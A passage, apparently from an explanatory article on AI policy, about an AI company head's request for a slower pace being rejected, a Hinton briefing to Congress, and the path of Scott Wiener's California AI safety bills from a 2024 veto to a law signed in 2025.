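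Three years after the open letter, the head of an AI company asked for a slower pace, and Trump rejected the request. The members of Congress at Hinton's briefing had chosen to attend, so they were probably already more worried than their colleagues.

Legislators who do want to act may need longer than Hinton's year. In February 2024 a California state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced a milder bill, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, nearly two years after Wiener introduced the first bill.
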